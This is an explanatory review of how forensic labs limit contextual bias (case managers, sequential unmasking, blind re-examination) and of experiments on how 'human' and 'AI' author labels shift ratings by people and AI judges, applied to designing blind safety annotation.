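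## How do forensic laboratories decide what an examiner may know, and when?

A police file, like a chatbot developer's record, contains much that is useful for one purpose and irrelevant to another. A fingerprint examiner compares a trace, such as a smudged print from a crime scene, with reference material, such as a suspect's prints, and decides whether the same finger left both. A confession may be good evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether the ridges match. The suspect's prints can also affect how the examiner reads the smudge, but the examiner needs them to make the comparison. Forensic scientists therefore ask which facts to withhold from an examiner, and for how long, instead of whether to blind the examiner at all.

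### The Mayfield error

After the train bombings in Madrid, senior FBI examiners declared themselves 100% certain that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. They were wrong, and the US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that confirmation bias had contributed. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, identify four ways other information could have misled the examiners. A computer search had already picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints without first analysing each one alone. They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. And the colleagues who checked the identification knew what the first examiner had decided.

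Contextual bias occurs when information about the case changes how an examiner reads the evidence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies that found such effects in 16 forensic fields, including DNA mixtures and bloodstain patterns. They chose studies with positive results, so the list doesn't show how often context makes no difference. Examiners can also be inconsistent for reasons other than context. In one study, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints on two occasions reached different conclusions 10% of the time. A single changed verdict is therefore weak evidence of contextual bias, and the most informative experiments assign the context at random.

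*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes one such experiment. Participants compared the face of an unknown criminal with three possible matches. If they read that one of the three had committed similar crimes before, they judged that person to look more like the criminal and more often made a false identification. The researchers had assigned the criminal histories at random. All three were innocent, yet 57% of participants identified one of them. Some would presumably have done so without any histories, so the 57% does not measure the bias.

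*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review, describes tests in which expert fingerprint examiners reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when irrelevant context changed. Itiel Dror, who studies bias in expert decisions, has co-written much of this literature and helped design the main remedies, so the field has fewer independent sources than its number of publications suggests.

In a 2017 survey reported in the magazine *For the Defense*, 71% of forensic scientists saw cognitive bias as a problem for forensic science as a whole and 52% saw it as a problem in their own discipline, but only 26% thought it could affect them personally. Dror argues that examiners can't overcome bias through willpower, and that trying to suppress it can even strengthen it. The remedies below change what examiners see instead of relying on them to ignore information that could bias them.

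### What counts as task-relevant

The title of the US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* gives the basic principle. Information is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to apply the method correctly. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, used this test in an experiment on predicting whether an offender would reoffend. They counted a fact as relevant if the prediction tool required it and irrelevant otherwise.

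This test is stricter than asking whether a fact would help the examiner guess the right answer. A fingerprint examiner who leaned towards a match whenever the suspect had confessed might well be right more often. But the court wants to know what the prints show, and it will hear about the confession separately. In Dror's example, a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, so the eyewitness's account reaches the court twice, as testimony and as an influence on the DNA result. An author's reputation also counts twice when both the reviewer and the editor take it into account.

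Laboratories need more than a definition of relevant information to decide what an examiner may know. In *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) found no consensus among analysts about which information their work required. They concluded that each discipline must agree on this before a laboratory can manage contextual information properly.

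### The case manager

Once a laboratory has settled what is relevant, it can appoint a case manager, who may know everything about the case. The case manager screens messages from police and lawyers and passes on only what the examiner needs. This screening can remove details such as a suspect's criminal history. According to Dror, fingerprint examiners learn that history over 40% of the time, because it appears in the formal request for their work.

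Screening can also mean delaying information that an examiner may need later. Fingerprint databases return a ranked list of candidates, and the ranking can sway the examiner. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner first judges them in random order and then sees the computer's ranking and similarity scores. If these change the examiner's decision, the examiner has to document and justify the change.

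A case manager can't remove context that is part of the evidence. A handwriting analyst who examines the letters in a threatening note will also read the threat.

### Evidence first, suspect second

The case manager eventually has to hand over some facts that are both relevant and biasing. An examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may see its features in a smudged trace, and then count those features as evidence of a match. Sequential unmasking, which a group of researchers proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, is meant to prevent this circular reasoning. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, together with other researchers, proposed a stricter form called linear sequential unmasking:

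1. The examiner studies the trace alone and documents what it shows.
2. The examiner records a level of confidence in those judgments, for instance as a score or a colour code.
3. The examiner receives the reference material and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner may then revise the analysis of the trace, but only within limits.

The 2008 version allowed any number of changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They don't want to ban changes, however, because the suspect's print can alert an examiner to an oversight. Their compromises include capping the proportion of the analysis that an examiner may alter and allowing additions but not deletions.

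They give most attention to a rule based on confidence. In an invented example, an examiner marks 12 features in a smudged print, nine with high confidence and three with low confidence. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner wants to drop two of the low-confidence features and one of the high-confidence ones. The examiner need only explain dropping the first two, having already marked them as tentative. For the high-confidence feature, the laboratory could require blind review by another examiner or forbid the change. If most of the 12 features had been low-confidence, several examiners could have analysed the smudged print independently and agreed on a reading before any of them saw the suspect's print.

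A laboratory can also use the confidence ratings to measure how much the reference material influences its examiners, by counting the firm judgments they revise after seeing it. In an FBI study that Dror and colleagues cite, one erroneous identification involved substantial revisions of this kind.

Sequencing guarantees less than blinding. It ensures that the examiner records one judgment before learning the biasing fact, but the examiner still reaches the final conclusion after learning it. The same would be true of labelling AI outputs in two passes.

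### The second examiner

In blind re-examination, a second person repeats the work without knowing the first result. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite several studies in which examiners who knew a colleague's opinion tended to agree with it, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Dror recounts that an Oregon court accepted this reasoning in April 2024. The judge barred the prosecution from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known what they were.

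A second examiner has to work without seeing the first examiner's result or irrelevant context such as a police summary. If both examiners have read the same summary, they may make the same mistake for the same reason. Likewise, a second annotator's label adds less than it seems to if that annotator saw the first label.

### Putting information in order

Linear sequential unmasking suits tasks that compare a trace with a known sample. A pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has nothing comparable to a suspect's fingerprint, and has to combine many kinds of information. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version for any forensic decision, intended to make examiners more consistent as well as less biased. It orders information by three criteria, which Quigley-McBride and colleagues define as follows:

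- Biasing power is how strongly the information could incline the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs, feelings or knowledge of the person interpreting it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

Examiners should begin with information that is highly relevant and objective and has little biasing power. Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet for this, on which staff rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. Low ratings favour early use. The ratings below are some of those they suggest for fingerprint work and similar tasks.

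| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Database ranking of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's age, race or criminal history | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample and the confession both have high biasing power, but the examiner needs only the sample. A laboratory would therefore delay showing the examiner the sample and withhold the confession. Relevance mainly determines whether an examiner sees a fact, and biasing power helps determine when. The worksheet has no formula for combining the three ratings, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave laboratories to decide whether a high rating should rule a fact out entirely. The ratings are judgments, although experiments informed them.

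An organiser could rate details about where chatbot replies came from in the same way. If annotators are judging whether a reply is harmful, the developer's name might get a 5 for irrelevance, while the user's age might get a 1 if the question is about painkillers.

### When examiners need the context

The usual objection to withholding context is that examiners cannot do their job without it. The death of George Floyd is a well-known example. Floyd died after a police officer knelt on his neck, and a video of it circulated widely. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy chose not to watch the video beforehand, to avoid bias. The autopsy found no overt airway injury consistent with strangulation, but found fentanyl and heart disease. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, argue that the events before a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation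 and that nobody should ever hide them from the pathologist. They would rather withhold the race of the people involved.

Dror, in *Cognitive bias*, a presentation to the US National Academies, calls the pathologist's decision an incorrect use of the method. He notes that the 2021 paper advised investigators to consider whether the video might guide the autopsy more than bias it. That advice is sensible but hard to apply. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* illustrates the same method with a pathologist who examines the body first, because the body is objective, relevant and minimally biasing. People who accept all three criteria can evidently still disagree about which evidence to examine first.

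The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) describes the death of a 24-year-old man in a tribal prison in Montana. The pathologist, Deland Weyrauch, found signs of muscle breakdown that can stop the heart, but could not have told from the body alone whether restraint or a drug overdose had caused it. Prison video showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair, which gave no reason to blame the restraint. According to an ambulance record, he had described taking four bottles of psychiatric medication as his first suicide attempt. Weyrauch ruled the death a suicide.

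Advocates of sequencing can reply that it would only have delayed the video and the ambulance record. That is a good answer when the examiner can easily look at the evidence again, but a weaker one for an autopsy. The pathologist decides along the way where to cut and what to test, so information that arrives afterwards may come too late to guide those decisions. Annotators are in a much better position because they can reread a chatbot's reply as often as they like.

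### Cost and evidence

Case managers and second examiners also cost money. The National Academies found that American death investigation has too few pathologists and that some offices rely on personal phones and fax machines. They still recommended rigorous peer review of at least 10% of each office's cases every year, which suggests that a small organisation could re-examine a sample if it can't afford to check everything. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that staff can use their worksheet after a short training session and share one copy per case. But an examiner who works alone has to read a confession before rating it as highly biasing. The worksheet can help that examiner plan and document the work, but another person or software has to do the withholding.

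There is little evidence that sequencing improves real casework. Oberlader and Verschuere tested it in a preregistered experiment with 308 lay participants, who assessed the risk that a fictitious offender would commit another crime. One group received only the relevant facts. The others also received irrelevant facts, either before or after they applied a standard risk assessment tool. The irrelevant facts biased the final assessments equally whether participants received them before or after using the tool.

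Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded method would exclude irrelevant facts, not delay them. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance about what is relevant, so they probably often use irrelevant facts. The critics also noted that every participant learned the correct score from the tool before giving a final assessment, which doesn't happen in real cases. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a sound first step protects a later, freer judgment, and found that it did not. Experts might have done better than lay people. Even so, an organiser who wants a blind label should keep the first one on record and not assume that a label given after the reveal is equally protected.

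In real cases, it is rarely possible to tell whether an examiner was right. According to the National Academies, nobody knows how accurate manner-of-death rulings are, so there is no baseline for measuring improvement. Value-laden labels pose the same problem because they have no answer key.

### The dispute over a child's caretaker

After Dror, Melinek and colleagues published an experiment, *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (2021), pathologists and bias researchers clashed over which information was relevant. In the experiment, 133 members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, about 19% of those invited, read about a three-and-a-half-year-old who had died shortly after arriving at hospital with a skull fracture and bleeding around the brain. The medical findings were the same for everyone, but 65 participants, chosen at random, read that the child was Black and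 in the care of the mother's boyfriend, while the other 68 read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. They then ruled on the manner of death.

| Child and caretaker | Homicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, mother's boyfriend | 23 | 4 | 38 |
| White, grandmother | 9 | 19 | 40 |

More than half of each group would not commit to a verdict. Among the 55 who did, the odds of choosing homicide over accident were about 12 times as high for the Black child with the boyfriend (95% confidence interval 3 to 46). The researchers concluded that medically irrelevant information had biased the pathologists. They also examined Nevada death certificates for children under six whose deaths were ruled either homicide or accident. Of these, 36% of Black children's deaths were ruled homicides, compared with 24% of white children's. The researchers acknowledged that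 this gap could reflect a real difference in how the children died.

More than 80 forensic pathologists signed a letter demanding a retraction, and the medical examiners' association complained to Dror's university. The website newthinking quotes their main arguments. They argued that the caretaker's identity is medically relevant, citing a study in which the odds ratio for abuse was 169.2 when the caretaker was a boyfriend and 0.34 when it was a grandmother. They also objected that the experiment had changed race and caretaker together. If the pathologists in the experiment had responded only to the caretaker, the critics said, they had done their job properly and been branded as racist for it.

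The paper had already stated that it could not separate the two influences. One commentator, Ken Obenson, defended the design by arguing that varying race alone might have revealed the study's purpose. This is not very persuasive, because each pathologist read only one version of the case. The researchers could have used all four combinations of race and caretaker without giving any participant an extra clue. They would have needed more participants, though, since 55 verdicts split among four groups would leave about 14 in each.

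On relevance, the researchers accused their critics of the ecological fallacy, drawing a conclusion about an individual from facts about a group. In *For the Defense*, one of the researchers compares this to inferring someone's sex from their height. The critics replied that all medical diagnosis applies general statistics to individual patients. The critics have the stronger argument, because height changes the probabilities even though it doesn't settle a person's sex, and a caretaker's identity can change the probabilities too.

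The researchers' other replies are stronger. If investigators are more suspicious of boyfriends, they will detect or record more homicides by boyfriends, and those records will seem to justify the suspicion in the next case. A homicide ruling can also start a criminal investigation. The police and the jury will know who was looking after the child, so if the pathologist has already considered that fact, it is counted twice. The critics answered that manner-of-death rulings exist for public health statistics and that the courts misuse them. On that view, the caretaker's identity could be relevant to the statistic but improper to rely on in evidence against the boyfriend. The National Academies later urged courts to consider excluding statements about the manner of death.

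The journal declined to retract the paper after a biostatistician found that the analysis supported its conclusions, newthinking reports. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study* reports that the university dismissed the complaint. Neither decision could settle whether the caretaker is relevant, because that depends on what a ruling of homicide means. The National Academies found no agreed criteria for these rulings. For example, some jurisdictions classify every death in a vehicle collision as a homicide, while others classify some as accidents. Without a fixed rule, nobody can say which facts an examiner needs to apply it correctly, and the same is true of a label such as "harmful".

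Part of the work can be done blind even while the rule is in dispute. Dror suggests that a pathologist who doesn't know the child's race could judge from the X-rays whether the injuries are consistent with a fall. The pathologist wouldn't need to know who the caretaker was either.

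## How far do "human" and "AI" labels shift judgments of the same text?

Experiments on written text can change the stated author alone, whereas the experiment on the child's death changed race and caretaker together. In the text experiments published in 2025 and 2026, the effect of source labels ranged from undetectable to almost a full point on a five-point scale.

The experiments with human participants compared "human" labels with "AI" labels, some of which named ChatGPT or GPT-4. None compared one AI developer with another, as the Model A and Model B example does.

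### Ethical advice with and without names

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 of these dilemmas, after giving it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would be similar. They randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas. The first group saw only the dilemma and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read both answers, each labeled with its true source, and chose the more useful one. The third group made the same choice without seeing the sources.

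| What participants saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources shown | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The differences between the first and second rows and between the second and third are both statistically significant. The first is hard to interpret because the dilemma-only group said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which text was more useful. The fall of 19 points therefore mixes the effect of reading the advice with the effect of a different question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Only the labels change between the second and third rows, so the source-label effect is 6.9 percentage points. That was enough to turn a slight majority for Appiah into a slight majority for GPT-4, although the 53.2% was not significantly different from an even split.

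Participants also rated each answer's usefulness on a seven-point scale. They rated Appiah's answers 0.28 points higher than the model's when the sources were shown, and 0.11 points lower when the sources were hidden. The second difference could be due to chance. A company that used this study to evaluate its model could therefore have reported either a loss to the human expert or a tie, depending on whether the graders saw the sources.

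These participants were lay people. In a pilot, 17 academics and members of the clergy also judged the advice, but none of them saw the sources, so the study doesn't show whether expertise protects against the effect.

### When the text matters more

Meincke and colleagues used only true labels. Researchers who also put false labels on some texts can compare the label's influence with the actual author's. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) did this in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, using 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the other half. All 100 came from a larger collection, in which earlier readers had found them especially human.

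In the first experiment, participants read that the advice came from humans, read that it came from an AI, or read nothing about its source. The labels did not significantly affect any of the four ratings that the 641 people in the analysis gave. The real author mattered more, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58, whatever the label.

This null result is weaker than it looks. Festor and colleagues excluded almost a third of the original participants because they could not recall what they had read about the source, which left 268 people in the AI-label group but only 155 in the unlabelled one. If the groups started at similar sizes, the exclusions removed about half of the unlabelled group, and those who remained may no longer have been comparable with the others.

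A second experiment, with 500 people in the analysis, repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. This time the label had an effect, and participants rated advice they believed to be human at 3.91 for quality on average, against 3.60 for advice they believed to be from an AI. That is a Cohen's d of about 0.26 (the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). The real author had about twice as much influence, with a d of 0.53 in GPT-4's favour.

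The AI label also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions or experiences (d = 0.21). It is debatable whether this is bias, because GPT-4 has never been through a break-up, and a reader who takes the question literally has some reason to consider who wrote the advice. At the strict threshold that Festor and colleagues used, the labels had no significant effect on ratings of whether the author had recognised the friend's feelings or wanted to help.

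A text's style can itself be a source cue. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults read personal finance advice in the styles of a neutral AI assistant, a structured financial planner and a chatty online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten questions (d up to 0.60), and correct labels added little to these differences.

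False labels changed ratings on some questions. Labeling AI-style advice as coming from a planner or a forum raised its ratings for overall quality and for suitability to the situation, each by d = 0.42. But a correct AI label seems to have raised the suitability rating almost as much (d = 0.40), so on that question participants may have responded to the presence of any label.

### Flawed arguments under a human name

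The largest effect on people comes from an experiment with bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should go on fearing snakes because they always had. Each participant saw either the same stated author on every comment or no stated author. Whatever the label, people had written all of the comments with help from an AI.

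| Stated author | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. Participants rated flawed comments about 1.4 points below sound ones when there was no label, but only about half a point below when the comments were labeled as human. The human label therefore reduced the gap by roughly two thirds.

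People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished in 25 minutes on average instead of 28, and felt just as confident in their ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the label instead of working through the argument. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Mentioning AI did no harm as long as the human came first, apparently because participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas polished by AI.

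Labels may therefore matter most where the content is weak. This would be a serious problem for safety annotation, which exists largely to find bad replies. Researchers could also miss the effect if they looked only at average ratings. If one comment in ten had been flawed instead of one in two, the same bias would have moved the average by less than a tenth of a point.

The other experiments give this idea mixed support. In Kapadia and colleagues' study, the AI-style advice had the lowest ratings on most questions, and its ratings changed most when the label changed, while ratings of the planner-style advice hardly changed. But Festor and colleagues found no significant evidence that labels affected judgments of the weaker, human-written advice more than judgments of GPT-4's. This may be because the weaker texts were less satisfying but not wrong.

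### Labels that changed little

Several experiments found small effects or none. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels change how persuasive a text is. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies that few people had firm views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message and was told that it came from an expert AI model, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author.

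The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The increase under the AI label differed from the increase with no label by only 0.11 points. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or on whether they would share it.

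Inattention can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. A small effect is still possible. Among participants who believed their label, the text was 1.82 points less persuasive when labeled as AI than when labeled as human, a difference just short of statistical significance. Even the largest penalty in the main interval would have left more than two thirds of the persuasive effect. Both labels claimed expertise, which may have reassured readers who would have distrusted an ordinary chatbot.

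In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a random sample of 3,861 adults in Britain read an article about universal basic income in the style of the BBC's website. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had produced it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general.

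Both experiments suggest that a label affects what people think of a text more than what they think about its subject. Their results on accuracy differ, but the British study could detect smaller effects because it had about 1,900 people in each group, compared with a little over 500 in the American one. It also took place in mid-2024, when about half of the participants asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Among people who had first read a short explanation of the technology, the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller. Some of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity, in which case it has probably shrunk since.

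Two further experiments found no significant differences. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people read texts labelled as AI-written and 391 read texts with no stated source. The largest difference was in trustworthiness (d = 0.14). In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories average scores of 4.72 under a human label, 4.52 under an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The researchers had expected the unlabelled stories to score between the other two groups. The experiment had only about 250 readers across the three groups, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Festor and colleagues found for advice.

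### Why the results for people differ

One likely reason is the subject matter. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked people whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI on ten topics. People preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and preferred an AI only for technology. In a later experiment, participants read a piece of dating advice written by ChatGPT, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or another online worker. Those who saw the ChatGPT label rated the advice lower for effectiveness (d = 0.45), quality (0.30) and authenticity (0.59), and were less inclined to recommend following it (0.33).

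The effect was largest for authenticity, which partly concerns the author, and smallest for quality. Festor and colleagues also studied relationships and found weaker effects, but they used 100 texts, all chosen because they sounded human. Osborne and Bailey used only one piece of advice, and something in it may have made the ChatGPT label unusually damaging.

The prominence of the label also seems to matter. Festor and colleagues found a clearer effect in their second experiment, which put the label on every page, though other details had changed too. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people who correct translations, each participant saw both labels and could compare them. Their quality scores averaged 12.35 out of 15 for translations labelled AI and 13.67 for those labelled human (d = 0.65), and they made more revisions to the translations labelled AI. Annotators who repeatedly see two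 developers' names during a working day are probably more like these participants than like someone who reads one message with one label.

Researchers also measure the effect of an AI label against different baselines. Osborne and Bailey compared an AI label with a human label, while the British study compared it with no label. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of research on journalism, found few experiments that tested disclosure. Many of those changed other cues about who wrote the article at the same time, so the review could seldom isolate the effect of disclosing AI involvement.

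### Labels and AI judges

An AI judge reads the label as part of its prompt, and its training data may have shaped how it responds to human and machine authors. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 models to choose which of two versions of a story better matched a given style. The French writer Raymond Queneau had retold the story, a trivial one about a bus passenger, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these, in English translation, and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. The judges saw no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

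| Judges | Chose GPT-4's version: no labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions that all 14 had written. Swapping the labels still moved their choices by 25.8 points, so GPT-4's writing can't fully explain the effect.

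The label on the human version named Queneau, so it identified the author as famous as well as human. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar shift, but only with models, so the effects of fame and human authorship on people's judgments have not been separated.

For the Cockney version of the story, the models chose GPT-4's text 23% of the time under true labels and 90% under swapped ones. The reasons they gave changed too. One model, shown the true labels, praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's version as a sign of commitment to the accent, while others, shown swapped labels, called the same text caricatured or nearly incomprehensible. An organiser could not have found the bias by reading these explanations one at a time, because each sounds reasonable alone. In the second experiment, swapping the labels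 reversed the preferred text in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgments, though some of those reversals must be ordinary inconsistency, since models do not always repeat a choice even when nothing has changed.

Results for one style suggest that a flattering label doesn't always help weak work. GPT-4 was supposed to tell the story without the letter "e", but its attempt contained nine of them. Models chose this failed version 29% of the time when it was labeled as AI-written and 64% when it was labeled as human-written. For people, the same change of label lowered the rate from 39% to 18%, though these figures rest on just over 30 choices each. With people, a flattering label may help a flawed text mainly when the flaw takes effort to find. Anyone can see a forbidden letter, whereas fallacies are hard to spot, and even experts disagree about them.

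Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no source, a person, people from three countries and each of the four models by name, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Three of the four models agreed somewhat less with statements attributed to themselves, but the direction of the effect could vary by topic. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% for statements attributed to itself and about 95% for those attributed to the other models.

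Agreement dropped most when the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed the largest drops, 6% overall and 24% on international politics. It scored one statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. With that label, the score measured whether the opinion suited the speaker rather than whether the argument was convincing.

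Other studies found that labels shifted AI judges' ratings much less. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 versions of various models rate the reliability of proposed answers, and changed only the line naming the author. The same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the judge itself rather than to another model. This small favouritism did not make the models noticeably worse at catching mistakes. They corrected every wrong answer under either label in one task, but that task was too easy to reveal a difference. On a harder set of public questions, the first group of 18 versions was 0.11 percentage points more accurate when the wrong answers were attributed to them, with an interval from 1.25 points worse to 1.45 points better.

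Nahar and colleagues also gave their news comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had strongly affected people, but the models' ratings of logic did not differ significantly between any two conditions. However, the models separated sound comments from flawed ones less than people who saw no label did. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than flawed ones, compared with 1.24 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for each of the other two models.

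Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models can also rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own.

It is unclear why the labels swayed the literary judges so much and the judges of logic so little. The reason may be that literary style is a matter of taste, while a fallacy is a fault in an argument's structure that a model can check for regardless of who wrote it. Nahar and colleagues also used newer models, and asked for ratings where Haverals and Martin asked for choices. No study varied these differences one at a time. An organiser who plans to use an AI judge would do better to test it on the actual task than to rely on either result. This is easier than testing people, because a model can judge the same reply again under another label with no memory of the first attempt.

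### Choices exaggerate small preferences

The same bias can look very different in size depending on whether judges choose between texts or rate them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI judge compares 100 pairs of replies from Model A and Model B. In 70 pairs, one reply is better by at least half a point, and each model wins 35. In the other 30, the judge sees almost no difference, and each model would win 15 without labels. If Model A's name adds a tenth of a point to its ratings, the 70 clear results stay the same, but Model A wins all 30 close pairs and its share of wins rises from 50% to 65%. The 0.105-point advantage that Satla and Nagaraj found could matter in this way if a developer used such ratings to choose between similar answers.

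Labels such as "harmful" and "acceptable" work more like choices than like ratings, so a slight preference can reverse them in borderline cases.

Percentages from different choice experiments aren't always comparable either. The 13.7-point shift for Haverals and Martin's human judges is the difference between results with true labels and results with swapped labels, so it includes both the disadvantage of a true AI label and the advantage of a false human one. Meincke and colleagues compared true labels with no labels. The same comparison in Haverals and Martin's literary experiment gives a shift of 7.5 points, from 55.3% to 47.8%, close to the 6.9 points Meincke and colleagues found for ethical advice.

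### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

Telling a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans requires a group that sees no label, as with Smith's and Inoua's names in peer review. Even with such a group, choices between two texts can't separate the two effects, because any gain for one text is a loss for the other. The table therefore shows average ratings from experiments that included an unlabelled group. The figures for Meincke and colleagues are derived from the coefficients of their statistical model.

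| What people rated | "Human" | No label | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues: flawed comments | 3.35 | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| Meincke and colleagues: Appiah's advice | 5.18 | 4.94 | – |
| Meincke and colleagues: GPT-4's advice | – | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment: GPT-4's advice | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment: human advice | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
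| *Know Your Author*: short stories | 4.72 | 4.37 | 4.52 |

For the flawed comments, the gap of 0.82 points between the two labels came entirely from the "human" label raising scores. Comments labelled "AI" did no worse than unlabelled ones, but if Nahar and colleagues had not included an unlabelled group, the gap would have looked like prejudice against AI. For the ethical advice, Appiah's name raised his score by about 0.24 points and the AI label lowered GPT-4's by about 0.15, although the drop was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues' averages look more like a penalty for AI, but the labels had no significant effect in that experiment, and the unlabelled group had shrunk most. The averages for the short stories fit neither pattern, and chance could explain them.

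Osborne and Bailey's results also suggest a penalty for the AI label. Their label experiment had no unlabelled group, but participants in an earlier experiment had rated the same ChatGPT advice without knowing its source, giving it 5.89 out of 7 for effectiveness. In the label experiment, it scored 5.85 when attributed to an online worker and 5.30 when attributed to ChatGPT. The comparison isn't exact, since the earlier participants also rated a human's advice, which they liked less, and the contrast could have made ChatGPT's look better.

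For AI judges, Satla and Nagaraj used an anonymous version of each answer as a baseline to split the 0.105-point difference into two parts. Labeling an answer with the judge's own name added about 0.058 points, and labeling it with another model's name subtracted about 0.047, though the second figure is compatible with no effect.

An unlabelled text isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because readers may guess at an author anyway. Comparing labelled with unlabelled texts still helps an organiser decide which labels to remove. Suppose annotators rate legal memos, some by lawyers and some by models, and react as Nahar and colleagues' participants did to flawed comments. If the organiser deleted only the "AI" labels, the "human" label would still raise the ratings of the lawyers' weak memos, and the gap between them and the models' weak memos would grow slightly, from 0.82 points to 0.95.

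## Do cues about the author or an earlier label change safety labels?

Safety annotators may see information about a text's author, or a label that another annotator or a model has already given. Either cue can change their own labels substantially. Facts about a human author sometimes change what a text means, because the same word can be an insult from one person and a greeting from another, but the words "written by AI" above a piece of advice don't change what the advice means.

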